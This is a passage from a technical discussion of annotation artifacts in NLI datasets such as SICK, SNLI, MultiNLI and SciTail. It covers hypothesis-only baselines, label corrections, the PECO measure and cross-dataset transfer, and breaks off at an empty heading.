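A classifier that uses only negation finds 86.4% of the contradictions, more than the full system does, but no entailments. One that uses only overlap finds almost two thirds of the entailments and no contradictions. Lai and Hockenmaier did not report a classifier that uses just these two features together. Adding hypernyms, which are more general words such as "fruit" for "lemon", to overlap gains just 1.8 points, so they are not as strong a clue as negation.

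At most 61% of the pairs with a negation were contradictions, so the 86.4% does not mean that a pair with a negation is almost certainly a contradiction. The 500 pairs include 74 contradictions and 282 neutral pairs. A classifier with a single yes-or-no feature can give only two answers, here "contradiction" if there is a negation and "neutral" if there isn't. It must therefore have found 64 of the contradictions and wrongly labelled 41 neutral pairs as contradictions. The share is below 61% if some of the entailments also contained a negation.

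### A rule instead of a habit

Negation also signals contradiction in SNLI and MultiNLI, but in those datasets the pattern comes from the writers' habits. One of the rewriting rules in SICK was to produce a sentence with the opposite meaning, and a standard way to do this was to insert a negation. Captions rarely mention what is absent from a picture, so most of the negations in SICK probably come from this rule.

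A rule can introduce a pattern into far more of the data than a habit can. Gururangan and colleagues found that none of the five words most indicative of contradiction in SNLI occurs in more than 3.2% of its contradictions. SICK's 86.4% is not exactly comparable, because it covers three words in either sentence, but the difference is very large.

Suppose that, among pairs made by the same rule, a negation reveals nothing more about the label. Then

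p(label | negation) = sum over rules of [p(rule | negation) × p(label | rule)].

If nearly all negations come from one rule, and annotators usually label the pairs it produces as contradictions, then negation predicts contradiction. Annotators can weaken the link by giving some of these pairs another label, but it remains as long as they label most of them contradictions.

The division between written and judged data is therefore less clear in SICK than it first appears. A rule for producing a sentence with the opposite meaning makes one label likely, much like the instruction to an SNLI worker to write something definitely false. But in SICK, annotators decided the final label, and the makers could have changed the rule, for instance by negating both sentences of some entailed pairs, so that "The turtle isn't following a fish" entails "The turtle isn't following a red fish". To get the same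 effect in elicited data, researchers have to change what many different writers find easy to think of.

### One man or two

SICK's annotators did not know that the sentences were captions, and had only short examples of the three relations to guide them. Many sentences begin with "a man" or "a woman", and the annotators had no instructions on whether the man in one sentence was the same man in the other. SNLI's makers later reduced this problem by telling workers that both sentences described the same photograph.

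One pair consists of "An Asian woman in a crowd is not carrying a black bag" and the same sentence without "not". The sentences cannot both be true if they describe the same woman, but they can if they describe two different women. The annotators judged that the first sentence contradicted the second, but that the second was neutral toward the first. These labels are inconsistent, because two sentences that cannot both be true contradict each other in either order. But each annotator judged a pair in only one direction, so different people could make different assumptions about whether there was one woman or two without anyone noticing the conflict.

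In *Correcting Contradictions*, Kalouli, Real and de Paiva found 611 pairs, about 6% of the dataset, in which contradiction held in only one direction. In 327 of them the first sentence contradicted the second but the second was neutral toward the first, and in 276 it was the other way round. In the remaining 8, the first sentence entailed the second while the second contradicted the first.

The same researchers had examined 108 of the 611 pairs for *Textual Inference*, and traced 81 to uncertainty about whether the sentences referred to the same person or thing. Some of the others contained ungrammatical or absurd sentences, such as "A motorcycle is riding standing up on the seat of the vehicle", which annotators may have corrected in different ways. In one of the eight strangest pairs, annotators judged that cracking an egg into a bowl entailed cracking it into a dish, but that cracking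 it into a dish contradicted cracking it into a bowl. They may have thought of a bowl as a kind of dish in the first case and as an alternative to a dish in the second.

One-way entailments had far fewer problems of reference. Kalouli and colleagues checked all 1,513 pairs in which the first sentence entailed the second but not the reverse, and judged 178 of them wrong, only two because of reference. This is to be expected. "A woman in a red shirt is walking" entails "A woman is moving" whether or not the sentences describe the same woman, because if the first is true, some woman is moving. Most contradictions, however, depend on both sentences describing the same person or event, as in the example of the boats that sank in two oceans.

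The missing instruction probably also strengthened the negation artifact. If a rewrite replaces "sitting" with "standing", an annotator who imagines two people will call the pair neutral, while "There is no man sitting" still looks like a contradiction. Lai and Hockenmaier's antonym results fit this explanation. Their list of opposites, taken partly from the training pairs, included sit–stand, boy–girl and cat–dog. When they added the list to overlap, it identified no contradictions, although they had expected it to help with them. It mainly helped separate entailments from neutral pairs, because many neutral pairs contained mutually exclusive words.

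### Correcting the labels

Kalouli and colleagues repaired the inconsistent pairs by assuming that both sentences were about the same people and event, provided that each described a single action and the two were close in meaning. Under this rule, a man getting off a car contradicts a man getting into one. "There is no man singing and playing the guitar" remains neutral toward "A man is playing a guitar", because he might be playing without singing. Treating every "a man" as a new man would have made most of the inconsistent pairs neutral, and SICK already had few contradictions. Changing "a man" to "the man" would have altered the sentences.

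The researchers call this a compromise, and deciding what counts as "close in meaning" requires judgment. Others later re-examined about 400 pairs whose corrected labels differed from the originals and found problems with roughly 100 of them.

Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*, then relabeled the whole dataset. They first ran five logic-based inference programs on it. They accepted an entailment or contradiction label if at least three programs and the original annotators agreed on it, and a neutral label only if all five programs and the annotators agreed. This settled about two thirds of the pairs, though an error that the original annotators shared with enough of the programs would have survived. The researchers labeled the other 3,138 pairs by hand, with three people judging each pair, in a project that took two years.

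For the pairs they judged by hand, they could give two labels, one for strict logic and one for common sense. Cutting an onion doesn't strictly entail slicing it, for example, but most people would accept the inference. The two labels differed for 307 pairs.

Kalouli and colleagues' table implies that 1,064 pairs (10.7%) changed label under the strict reading, slightly more than the figure of about 9% they report. A further 112 pairs were too ungrammatical or absurd to label. Most of the pairs that changed label, 699, moved from neutral to contradiction. The number of contradictions rose by almost half, to 2,148.

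Not all of these changes corrected clear mistakes. The guidelines treat "A woman is walking" and "A man is walking" as a contradiction, on the assumption that both sentences describe the same person. This rule is consistent, but an annotator who labelled the pair neutral had not misread either sentence.

To see how the new labels affected scores, the researchers trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the original labels and on the strict ones. They tested each version on 4,927 pairs with both sets of labels.

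| Model | Labels used in training | Tested on original labels | Tested on strict labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Original | 85.3% | 80.6% |
| BERT | Strict | 82.9% | 81.4% |
| RoBERTa | Original | 90.5% | 83.9% |
| RoBERTa | Strict | 85.6% | 87.9% |

Changing only the test labels to the strict ones lowered BERT's score by 4.7 points and RoBERTa's by 6.6. Training on the strict labels as well recovered 4 points for RoBERTa but less than one for BERT. The common-sense labels gave similar results.

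The losses come from the 575 test pairs whose labels changed. RoBERTa trained on the original labels scored 92.4% on the unchanged pairs and 19.5% on the changed ones. Kalouli and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that the changed pairs are inherently difficult and ambiguous. Some certainly are, but the published scores also support a simpler explanation, that the model had learned the original annotators' convention and was now marked wrong for following it. It got about 4,459 of the original test labels right, about 4,021 of them on unchanged pairs, so it must have reproduced the old label on some 438 of the 575 changed pairs, or 76%. Training on the strict labels raised its score on the changed pairs to 57.2%.

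The logic-based programs also did poorly on the changed pairs, scoring at most 42%. This is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because every changed pair had failed the agreement test that included those programs.

Relabeling had less consistent effects on performance outside SICK. Training RoBERTa on the common-sense labels instead of the original ones raised its accuracy from 51.4% to 57.3% on MultiNLI's matched data, but only from 52.2% to 53.0% on SNLI. BERT's accuracy fell slightly on both.

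The corrections also don't settle what contradiction should mean in NLI. *Reverse-engineering NLI* (Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) still describes the task's logical properties as "poorly understood and often mischaracterized".

### Tsuchiya's comparison with SNLI

Tsuchiya compared SICK and SNLI directly by training a hypothesis-only model on each. His classifier was Naive Bayes, which chooses the label y with the highest value of

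P(y) × P(x₁ | y) × P(x₂ | y) × … × P(xₙ | y),

where P(y) is the label's share of the training data and x₁ to xₙ are the words of the hypothesis. He then used a sign test to compare its answers with the majority baseline.

On SNLI, the classifier scored 63.3% against a baseline of 34.3%, a difference far too large to be due to chance. On SICK, it scored 56.7%, the same as the baseline. It labelled 4,919 of the 4,927 test pairs "neutral" and the other eight "entailment".

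SICK and SNLI both consist of simple descriptions of everyday scenes, and only 0.15% of the words in SICK's test pairs are missing from SNLI's training data. Topic and vocabulary are therefore unlikely to explain the difference, and Tsuchiya suggests that the way the sentences were composed may be the cause. Sentence lengths fit this explanation. SNLI's hypotheses are much shorter than its premises, while SICK's premises average 9.8 words and its hypotheses 9.5, because both sentences of a pair went through the same process.

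SICK may still have artifacts despite this result. Besides overlap, a hypothesis-only model cannot use negation in the premise, as when the premise is "There is no man wearing a black helmet and pushing a bicycle" and the hypothesis is that one man is doing so. Lai and Hockenmaier counted negations in either sentence, so their classifier, unlike Tsuchiya's, could use the negation in such pairs.

His test was also less sensitive on SICK than on SNLI. The classifier had 4,500 training pairs for SICK and about 549,000 for SNLI, so it had much less chance to learn which words go with which label in SICK. Neutral pairs also outnumber contradictions by 3.8 to 1 in SICK's training data, so Naive Bayes prefers "contradiction" to "neutral" only when the words of a hypothesis are together more than 3.8 times as probable under contradiction. In SNLI, where the labels are balanced, any ratio above 1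 is enough. SICK's hypotheses could therefore contain a moderately strong clue that doesn't change any of the classifier's answers.

Tsuchiya also checked whether two neural networks trained on complete SNLI pairs used the clues. He replaced every word of the test premises with a symbol for an unknown word, and the networks still scored 54.1% and 48.6%. They scored 66.0% and 56.7% on the pairs that Naive Bayes had labeled correctly, and 33.7% and 34.7% on the rest, which is about chance. He did not repeat this experiment on SICK.

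## One test applied to ten datasets

Tsuchiya compared an elicited dataset, SNLI, with a judged one, SICK, but the two also differ in size and label balance. In the same year, Poliak and colleagues ran a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets: two elicited, five judged and three recast. Their scores make it possible to check whether the gap between SNLI and SICK comes from how people made the data or from some other difference.

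### The model and its scores

The model is a simplified version of InferSent, a neural network that did well on SNLI at the time. It represents each word as a list of 300 numbers learned from web text, processes the hypothesis forwards and backwards, condenses the result into one vector for the whole sentence, and passes that vector to a small classifier. Poliak and colleagues removed the part of InferSent that encodes the premise in the same way and compares the two vectors. They trained and tested a separate copy of the model on each dataset.

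The table shows accuracy on the test sets. MultiNLI's test labels were not public, so its figures come from the two development sets.

| Dataset | Kind | Pairs (approx.) | Hypothesis only | Majority baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Elicited | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% | +34.7 |
| MultiNLI, matched | Elicited | 425,000 in all | 55.5% | 35.5% | +20.1 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | Elicited | | 55.2% | 35.2% | +20.0 |
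| SciTail | Judged | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% | +6.5 |
| JOCI | Judged | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% | +5.4 |
| SICK | Judged | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% | 0 |
| MPE | Judged | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% | 0 |
| Add-One | Judged | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% | 0 |
| SPR | Recast | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% | +21.1 |
| FN+ | Recast | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% | +3.6 |
| DPR | Recast | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |

On the four datasets with no gain, the model gave every pair the same label.

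### SciTail: premises from a search

SciTail's hypotheses come from multiple-choice science questions. Khot, Sabharwal and Clark (2018), in *SCITAIL*, turned each question and its correct answer into a statement by hand, for example that stems carry water through a system of tubes. They then searched a huge collection of web text for the words in the question and answer, and kept the 40 best-matching sentences as possible premises. Five crowd workers decided whether each sentence fully supported the statement, partly supported it or was unrelated to it.

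Khot and colleagues labeled full support as entailment and unrelated sentences as neutral. They discarded cases of partial support and cases on which fewer than four workers agreed. They also dropped contradiction as a label because it hardly ever occurred in a pilot. This left 27,026 pairs based on 1,834 questions.

Nobody wrote either text to fit a label, yet the hypothesis-only model gained 6.5 points. This gain is hard to interpret because many pairs share a hypothesis, and the model must give the same answer to every pair with the same hypothesis. Its score on the 2,126 test pairs therefore depends on 171 decisions, one per question, so luck may have played a part. The model cannot have memorized the answers, since no question appears in both the training and test data. Perhaps web pages support short, well-known facts more often than detailed ones, but this explanation is untested.

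The size of the gain also depends on the mix of labels. The model scored 66.56% on both the development set and the test set. On the development set, where the two labels are almost equally common, this is 16.2 points above the baseline. On the test set, about 60% of the pairs are neutral, so the same accuracy counts for much less. (The label counts that Khot and colleagues give put the test baseline at 60.4%, not 60.0%, which would reduce the gain to 6.2 points.)

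SciTail's premises contain a stronger clue than its hypotheses. In *End-Task Oriented Textual Entailment via Deep Explorations of Inter-Sentence Interactions*, Yin, Schütze and Roth (2018) trained one model on the premises alone and another on the hypotheses alone. On SciTail's test set, the premise-only model scored 73.4% and the hypothesis-only model 65.1%. The premise-only model also outperformed two established NLI models that used both texts. On SNLI, the order was reversed, with the premise-only model scoring 33.5%, slightly below the baseline, and the hypothesis-only model 68.7%.

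SNLI's premise-only score is low because writers produced one hypothesis per label for every premise, so a premise alone carries no information about the label. In SciTail, a search supplied many premises for each hypothesis. In both datasets, the stronger clue to the label is in the text added to the fixed one, which is the hypothesis in SNLI and the premise in SciTail.

Yin and colleagues left the cause of SciTail's premise clue open, but it may be the form of the sentences. In an example from Khot and colleagues, the supporting sentence is a general statement about how trees transport water, and the unrelated one is an instruction to cut plant stems and put them in a pan of water. An instruction is unlikely to support any scientific statement, so a model could learn to answer "neutral" whenever the premise is an instruction.

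### MPE: captions from the right or wrong photograph

*Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (Lai, Bisk and Hockenmaier, 2017) introduced MPE (Multiple Premise Entailment) as a dataset with few trivial inferences from single words. Each premise consists of four captions of the same photograph. The hypothesis is a simplified version of a fifth caption, either of that photograph or of another one, and shares at most half its words with the premise.

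This procedure may explain why the hypothesis-only model gained nothing. The label probably depends a lot on whether the hypothesis comes from the same photograph as the other four captions. But the hypothesis is an ordinary caption either way, so its wording does not reveal whether the photographs match.

The zero gain on MPE is only weak evidence that its hypotheses are free of clues. Even the best model given both texts scored only 56.3%, about 14 points above the baseline, so models of the time learned little from MPE's 10,000 pairs.

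### Add-One: a single extra adjective

In *Most babies are little and most problems are huge*, Pavlick and Callison-Burch made the Add-One dataset by taking sentences from news, captions, internet forums and fiction and inserting one adjective into each. For example, "The attack killed at least 12 civilians" became "The deadly attack killed at least 12 civilians". Crowd workers then rated how likely the new sentence was to be true given the old one. In this example the new sentence follows from the old one, because an attack that kills 12 people is deadly. But most adjectives add information, and about 85% of the pairs are not entailments.

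The hypothesis-only model gained nothing here either, but the inserted adjective alone predicts most labels. Pavlick and Callison-Burch gave each test pair the most frequent label for its adjective in the training data. This scored 92%, close to the 93% that they report for human agreement. For instance, adding "brown" to a noun usually produces a sentence that does not follow, while adding "possible" usually produces one that does.

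The dataset was meant to test inferences that depend on the noun and the context as well as the adjective. A baby is normally a little baby, but someone who has control does not have little control. A rule that ignores the noun and the context should therefore not come within a point of human performance.

The inserted adjective is easy to spot by comparing the two texts but harder to spot in the hypothesis alone, which may contain other adjectives. This could be why the hypothesis-only model missed the clue. But the systems that Pavlick and Callison-Burch trained on both texts mostly missed it too, and the best scored 87%. With about 4,500 training pairs, these systems may have had too few examples of each adjective.

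### JOCI: statements generated by programs

For JOCI (the Johns Hopkins Ordinal Common-sense Inference corpus), Zhang and colleagues had programs generate inferences and workers rate them on a five-step scale from "impossible" to "very likely". The researchers removed about a quarter of the generated sentences because workers marked them as not making sense.

Most of the hypotheses came from templates. One program collected statements from news text and generalized them into patterns such as "person borrow ___ from library", which it linked to the concept of a book. When a premise mentioned a book, the program could fill in the blank. It also used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to produce statements of the form "X is a Y". The neural network trained on SNLI's entailed pairs supplied 1,211 of the roughly 33,000 generated pairs, so SNLI had little influence on JOCI's hypotheses.

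Poliak and colleagues got three labels by converting "very likely" to entailment, "impossible" to contradiction and the three ratings in between to neutral. The "X is a Y" statements may explain part of the model's 5.4-point gain. Zhang and colleagues found that workers mostly rated these statements either impossible or very likely, so the form alone makes a neutral label less likely. A reader can often choose between the other two labels without the premise, as with "The flooring is a horizontal surface". Nobody measured how much of the gain comes from such statements.

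Zhang and colleagues also compared elicited and generated hypotheses for the same SNLI premises, with workers rating both kinds on the five-step scale. A regression model predicted the ratings better for the elicited hypotheses, with a rank correlation of 0.40 against 0.27 for the generated ones. They concluded that the generated hypotheses were more varied and therefore harder. But some of the model's inputs came from neural networks trained on SNLI's training set, the source of the elicited pairs. Those networks may have been trained on the same pairs they scored, so the comparison probably favored the elicited hypotheses.

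### The recast datasets

White, Rastogi and colleagues (2017) created the three recast datasets in *Inference is Everything* by generating hypotheses automatically from existing annotations. The results differ so much that each dataset needs its own explanation.

SPR (Semantic Proto-Roles) is based on annotations about the participants in an event, such as whether they were aware of it or moved during it. A template turns each annotation into a hypothesis, for example that the experts were sentient in the event. The hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, while the best published result for a model given both the premise and the hypothesis was 80.6%.

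Some of this success comes from knowledge of the world. The model correctly classified "experts" and "Mr. Falls" as sentient and "the campaign" as not sentient. It failed on expressions such as "some" and "each side", which could refer to almost anything. Poliak and colleagues do not consider this use of background knowledge strictly wrong, but they advise researchers to know which items a model can answer this way, because the others are more interesting tests of inference.

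The templates probably contributed too. SPR covers 16 properties, each with 956 hypotheses in the development set, and for some properties nearly all hypotheses have the same label. For example, 96.3% share a label for whether a participant stayed still during the event, and 94.5% for whether it changed possession. A model that recognized only the property and always gave its most frequent label would average 74.9% on the development set, compared with 65.3% for the overall majority baseline and 86.2% for the hypothesis-only model. The templates could therefore account for nearly half of the hypothesis-only model's gain over the majority baseline.

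FN+ (FrameNet Plus) tests paraphrases. A program replaced a word in a sentence, and crowd workers had judged whether the replacement preserved the meaning. "That is the way the system works" counts as entailing "That is the way the framework works". It does not count as entailing the version with "road" instead of "way", or the ungrammatical "That is the way the system creations".

Poliak and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to recognize such broken sentences. They checked 200 hypotheses by hand, 50 for each combination of correct label and model answer. The table shows how many were grammatical.

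| Correct label | Model answered "entailed" | Model answered "not entailed" |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | 88% | 68% |
| Not entailed | 38% | 20% |

For both labels, hypotheses that the model classified as entailed were more often grammatical, which fits the suspicion, although the samples are small. The difference between the labels is much larger. Combined with the model's accuracy on each label, the sample implies that about 77% of the entailed hypotheses are grammatical, compared with only 24% of the others. Answering "entailed" for every grammatical hypothesis and "not entailed" for the rest would therefore be right about 76% of the time. The model scored 61%, so its result greatly understates how well grammar predicts the label.

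Poliak and colleagues also write that the model's improvement came mainly from the pairs that were not entailed, on which it scored 76.3% against a baseline of 56.8%. But 56.8% is the share of all pairs that have that label. A classifier that always answers "not entailed" gets all of those pairs right and all the entailed ones wrong. Compared with that classifier, the model did 24 points worse on the pairs that were not entailed and 44 points better on the entailed ones.

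In DPR (Definite Pronoun Resolution), each hypothesis repeats the whole premise but replaces a pronoun with a noun it could refer to, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient". Poliak and colleagues point out that this should make DPR ideal for a hypothesis-only model. A person can reject "People raise dogs because people are obedient" without seeing the premise.

On DPR, the hypothesis-only model did no better than chance, and neither did the best published model that used both the premise and the hypothesis, which scored 49.5%. The hypothesis-only result therefore reflects the limits of the models. A stronger model might score well on the hypotheses alone, but that would be a sign of common sense and not necessarily of an artifact.

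### Give-away words

To find which words had helped the model, Poliak and colleagues calculated p(label | word), the share of a word's occurrences that fall in hypotheses with a given label. A word that occurs only once gets a value of 1 for some label, so they listed only words that occurred at least five times.

They chose SNLI as an example of a dataset with a large gain and MPE as an example of one with none. For each label, they took the ten words with the highest values and sorted them by frequency. The table shows the first three words in each list.

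| Label | SNLI | MPE |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | instrument 0.90, touching 0.83, least 0.90 | an 0.57, gathered 0.58, girl 0.50 |
| Neutral | tall 0.93, competition 0.88, because 0.83 | smiling 0.56, An 0.60, for 0.56 |
| Contradiction | sleeping 0.88, driving 0.81, Nobody 1.00 | sitting 0.51, woman 0.55, men 0.56 |

The SNLI words are each strongly associated with one label, and many have an obvious connection to it. Seven of the ten contradiction words are about sleep or absence, including "asleep", "alone" and "empty". MPE's values are much lower, and its words show no such pattern. For example, "woman" has no apparent connection to contradiction.

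The z statistic that Gardner and colleagues use for single words, with a threshold of roughly 5, makes the contrast clearer. Assuming a third of the hypotheses have each label, "sleeping" has a z of about 12 in SNLI, where it occurs 108 times. All ten of SNLI's contradiction words exceed the threshold, but none of the 30 words listed for MPE does. The highest of those is "woman", with a z of about 4.1 and 80 occurrences. The counts are small in both datasets, so this comparison could miss weaker clues.

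Poliak and colleagues also counted the hypotheses that contain at least one word whose p(label | word) reaches a given value. In SNLI, the count falls gradually as the value rises above one third. In DPR, it drops sharply just above one half. This drop is expected because the entailed and not-entailed versions of a DPR sentence differ only in the noun that replaces the pronoun, so most words occur equally often with both labels.

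Hypothesis artifacts can come from grammar as well as from give-away words. FN+ has few frequent words with high values, but the grammar of its hypotheses still reveals a lot about the label, and a list of suspicious words would miss this.

### Is there a trend?

Poliak and colleagues noticed that the gains were smaller on judged and recast data than on elicited data, but they saw no "general trends" by method of construction. They are clearly right about recast data, where the gains range from zero to 21 points.

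The elicited and judged groups look more distinct. The smallest gain on elicited data is 20 points, about three times the largest gain on a judged test set. Part of this difference could come from the baselines, because a model can gain at most 66 points on SNLI but only 15 on Add-One. Dividing each gain by the largest possible gain gives 53% for SNLI, 31% for MultiNLI, 16% for SciTail, 13% for JOCI and zero for the other judged datasets. The elicited datasets still rank above the judged ones, although SPR now comes first overall, at 61%.

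SciTail's development set is an exception, with a gain of 33% of the maximum, slightly more than MultiNLI's. If Poliak and colleagues had reported only development sets, the two groups would overlap on this measure.

Dataset size is a more serious problem for the comparison. The four datasets with no gain have 10,000 pairs or fewer, and the six with a gain have 25,000 or more, so size separates the two groups perfectly, while the method of construction does not. Size cannot explain everything, since SPR and FN+ are about equally large but have very different gains. But the model may show no gain on a small dataset only because it had too few examples to learn from.

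SNLI and MultiNLI also count for little more than one case, because some of the same people made both, using very similar instructions. The ten scores are good evidence that these two datasets have unusually strong hypothesis artifacts, but weaker evidence that judged datasets have few.

### A stronger model

In *PECO*, Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with newer models. For SICK and SNLI they used RoBERTa-large, which had already learned much about English from other text and so needed fewer examples. Given only the hypotheses, it scored 60.0% on SICK, 4.0 points above the majority baseline, and 71.6% on SNLI, 37.8 points above it.

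SICK's hypotheses therefore do contain clues that the older models missed. A gain of 4 points is about 200 of the 4,900 test pairs, too many to be due to chance. But the difference between the two datasets is as large as before, at 34 points.

A lack of training data is unlikely to be the main reason for SICK's low hypothesis-only score, although it may be for MPE, Add-One and DPR. Given both premise and hypothesis, the same kind of model reached 87.8% on SICK, so about 4,400 training pairs were enough for it to learn the task. If SICK's hypotheses had contained clues as strong as SNLI's, the model would probably have learned those too.

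Saxon and colleagues also tested an NLI version of FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. They say that annotators wrote claims that a Wikipedia passage supported, refuted or left open, and that these claims served as the premises. A premise-only model scored 30.2 points above the baseline. This fits the contrast between SNLI and SciTail, where the clue was in whichever text varied, the premise or the hypothesis.

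### A measure based on clusters

Besides accuracy, Saxon and colleagues used a measure they developed called PECO ("progressive evaluation of cluster outliers"), which shows whether similar hypotheses tend to have the same label. SICK scored 13.9 on PECO, and SNLI scored 14.

To calculate the score, the researchers first train a model on complete pairs. They then give it the test hypotheses without their premises and record the model's internal representation of each one, just before the step that produces a label. An algorithm sorts these representations into clusters, 50 in the standard version, so that each cluster contains hypotheses that the model represents in similar ways. For each cluster, the researchers compare the mix of labels with the mix in the whole test set:

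s = ⅓ × sum over labels of [P(label) − P(label | cluster)]².

If the hypotheses carry no information about the labels, every cluster has roughly the same mix of labels and s is close to zero. The researchers plot the share of clusters in which s exceeds each threshold. PECO is 100 times the area under that curve, so it rises when more clusters have an unusual mix or when the mix in those clusters becomes more extreme.

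The two measures disagree partly because of SICK's label imbalance, which also made Tsuchiya's test less sensitive on that dataset. A cluster in which 90% of the hypotheses are neutral raises SICK's PECO score because only 57% are neutral in the whole dataset. But "neutral" is the best guess both in the cluster and in the whole dataset, so knowing the cluster does not improve accuracy. Accuracy may therefore understate the clues in SICK.

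But PECO may overstate them. It counts every cluster equally, however few hypotheses the cluster contains, and its formula gives the highest values to clusters dominated by a rare label. A cluster made up entirely of contradictions has an s of 0.38 in SICK, where only 15% of the pairs are contradictions, but 0.22 in SNLI. So a few small clusters of negated sentences could raise SICK's score considerably.

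The near tie also depends on the settings. When Saxon and colleagues recalculated the scores with 50 clusters, SICK scored 6.2 to 7.9 and SNLI 9.8 to 11.3, depending on how far they compressed the representations. With 100 clusters, SICK scored higher, at 12.4 to 13.5 against SNLI's 10.0 to 12.5. When they instead used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the difference between two mixes of labels, SNLI scored higher in all 12 combinations of settings. The tie is therefore poor evidence that SICK's hypotheses reveal as much as SNLI's, though it is a better reason not to rely on accuracy alone when the labels are unbalanced.

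### Clues that need both texts

Hypothesis-only accuracy and PECO both miss clues that appear only when the premise and hypothesis are compared. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed how much this can matter by building deliberately flawed versions of SNLI.

In one version, they copied every example three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model sees the same sentence with three different labels and can only guess, while a model with both texts can read the answer from the premise. A premise-only model would also discover this flaw, so Feng and colleagues designed another version that neither kind of model can detect. They added one code letter to each premise and one to each hypothesis, and the combination of letters determined the label:

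| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C in premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each letter occurs once with every label, so a single letter doesn't help predict the label. If a dataset consisted only of these nine combinations, a model given one text could do no better than chance, but a model given both could label every example correctly without understanding either text.

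Feng and colleagues then looked for similar clues in the real SNLI. Their hypothesis-only BERT model scored 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%. This 4.5-point gain equals 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only model got wrong.

In one of these items, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the last noun of the premise is "camera". The hypothesis-only model predicted "entailment", but adding "camera" to the input changed the prediction to the correct label, "contradiction". The training data contain several captions of a child smiling at the camera, paired with a hypothesis that the child is crying. Feng and colleagues consider the extra noun useless to a person, so they attribute the whole gain to artifacts.

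This goes a little too far. People tend to smile at cameras, so the noun is weak evidence that the boy is not crying. In another of their examples, the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys. A train can be a toy, so the noun clearly bears on whether the hypothesis is true. Some of the 4.5 points probably come from ordinary word meaning. The constructed datasets alone prove the main point, that a dataset can pass a hypothesis-only test and still be trivially easy.

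Word overlap is a more common clue of this kind, and it occurs in judged data as well as elicited data. Khot and colleagues measured the average share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise, leaving out very common words:

| Dataset | Entailed pairs | Neutral pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| RTE-6 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| SNLI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
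| SciTail | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

RTE-6 comes from the sixth textual entailment challenge. Its hypotheses are based on summaries of news articles, and its premises are sentences that a search found in a news collection.

On SciTail, a baseline that used only the words and short word sequences shared by the two texts scored 70.6%, ten points above the majority baseline and more than either hypothesis-only model, although Khot and colleagues concluded that overlap offers "no easy wins" there. The model of Poliak and colleagues gained nothing on SICK, which has the widest difference in overlap of the four datasets, almost twice that of SNLI.

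## Training on written pairs, testing on judged ones

A model trained on SNLI can learn which words the dataset's writers used for each label. These clues should be useless on pairs that nobody wrote to fit a label, unless the program that formed the pairs happened to leave the same ones. Testing SNLI-trained models on judged datasets should show how much the clues matter outside SNLI, though judged datasets also differ from SNLI in topic, label balance and what counts as a contradiction, and any of these differences can lower a score.

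### Procedure or genre

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis chose three datasets that partly separate these factors. SNLI and MultiNLI share a procedure but not a genre, while SNLI and SICK both describe everyday scenes but were made by different procedures. The researchers trained six neural networks on SNLI, on MultiNLI, or on both. The table shows the accuracy of the strongest network, BERT.

| Trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on MultiNLI | Tested on SICK |
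|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.4% | 75.5% | 56.9% |
| MultiNLI | 80.4% | 84.0% | 55.0% |
| Both | 90.6% | not tested | 59.1% |

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compare each model's score on a new dataset with its score on the dataset it was trained on. BERT trained on SNLI loses 14.9 points on MultiNLI and 33.5 on SICK. BERT trained on MultiNLI loses 3.6 points on SNLI and 29.0 on SICK. Accuracy therefore seems to fall far more when the procedure for making the dataset changes than when the genre changes.

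They also conclude that training on several genres helps, since the loss from MultiNLI to SNLI is so small. That conclusion depends on which scores are compared. SNLI is the easier test, so a model trained on MultiNLI can lose little by moving to SNLI and still score well below a model trained on SNLI. Reading down a column compares models on the same pairs, and there the larger loss is on SNLI. Training BERT on MultiNLI instead of SNLI lowers its SNLI score by 10.0 points, while training it on SNLI instead of MultiNLI lowers its MultiNLI score by 8.5. The other five networks show the same reversal, losing 19.5 to 22.3 points on SNLI and 15.6 to 17.6 on MultiNLI.

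The result for SICK holds either way. Kalouli and colleagues' BERT, trained on SICK, scored 85.3% on the test half of the dataset. The SNLI-trained BERT scored about 28 points lower on the whole dataset.

### What 56.9% means on SICK

Always answering "neutral" would score about as well as the six networks trained on SNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested them on the version of SICK with 9,840 pairs. If that version is the standard one with 87 pairs removed, between 56.1% and 57.0% of its pairs are neutral. BERT scored 56.9%, and the other five networks scored between 53.1% and 56.7%.

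BERT labeled some neutral and entailed pairs as contradictions, so it was not simply answering "neutral" every time. It scored above the one third expected from picking among the three labels uniformly at random, so it must have carried over some ability from SNLI. Its score is low partly because SICK's labels are so unbalanced.

A model trained on SNLI has learned from data in which the three labels are equally common. If pairs with a given label looked alike in both datasets, one could correct its probabilities for SICK:

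p(label | pair, SICK) ∝ p(label | pair, SNLI) × (label's share in SICK / label's share in SNLI).

Suppose the model gives a pair a 60% chance of being a contradiction and a 40% chance of being neutral. Contradictions make up 14.7% of SICK and neutral pairs 56.5%. Correcting for these frequencies lowers the chance of a contradiction to 28%, so the answer should change to "neutral". The accuracies in the table do not include this correction.

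### A narrower notion of contradiction

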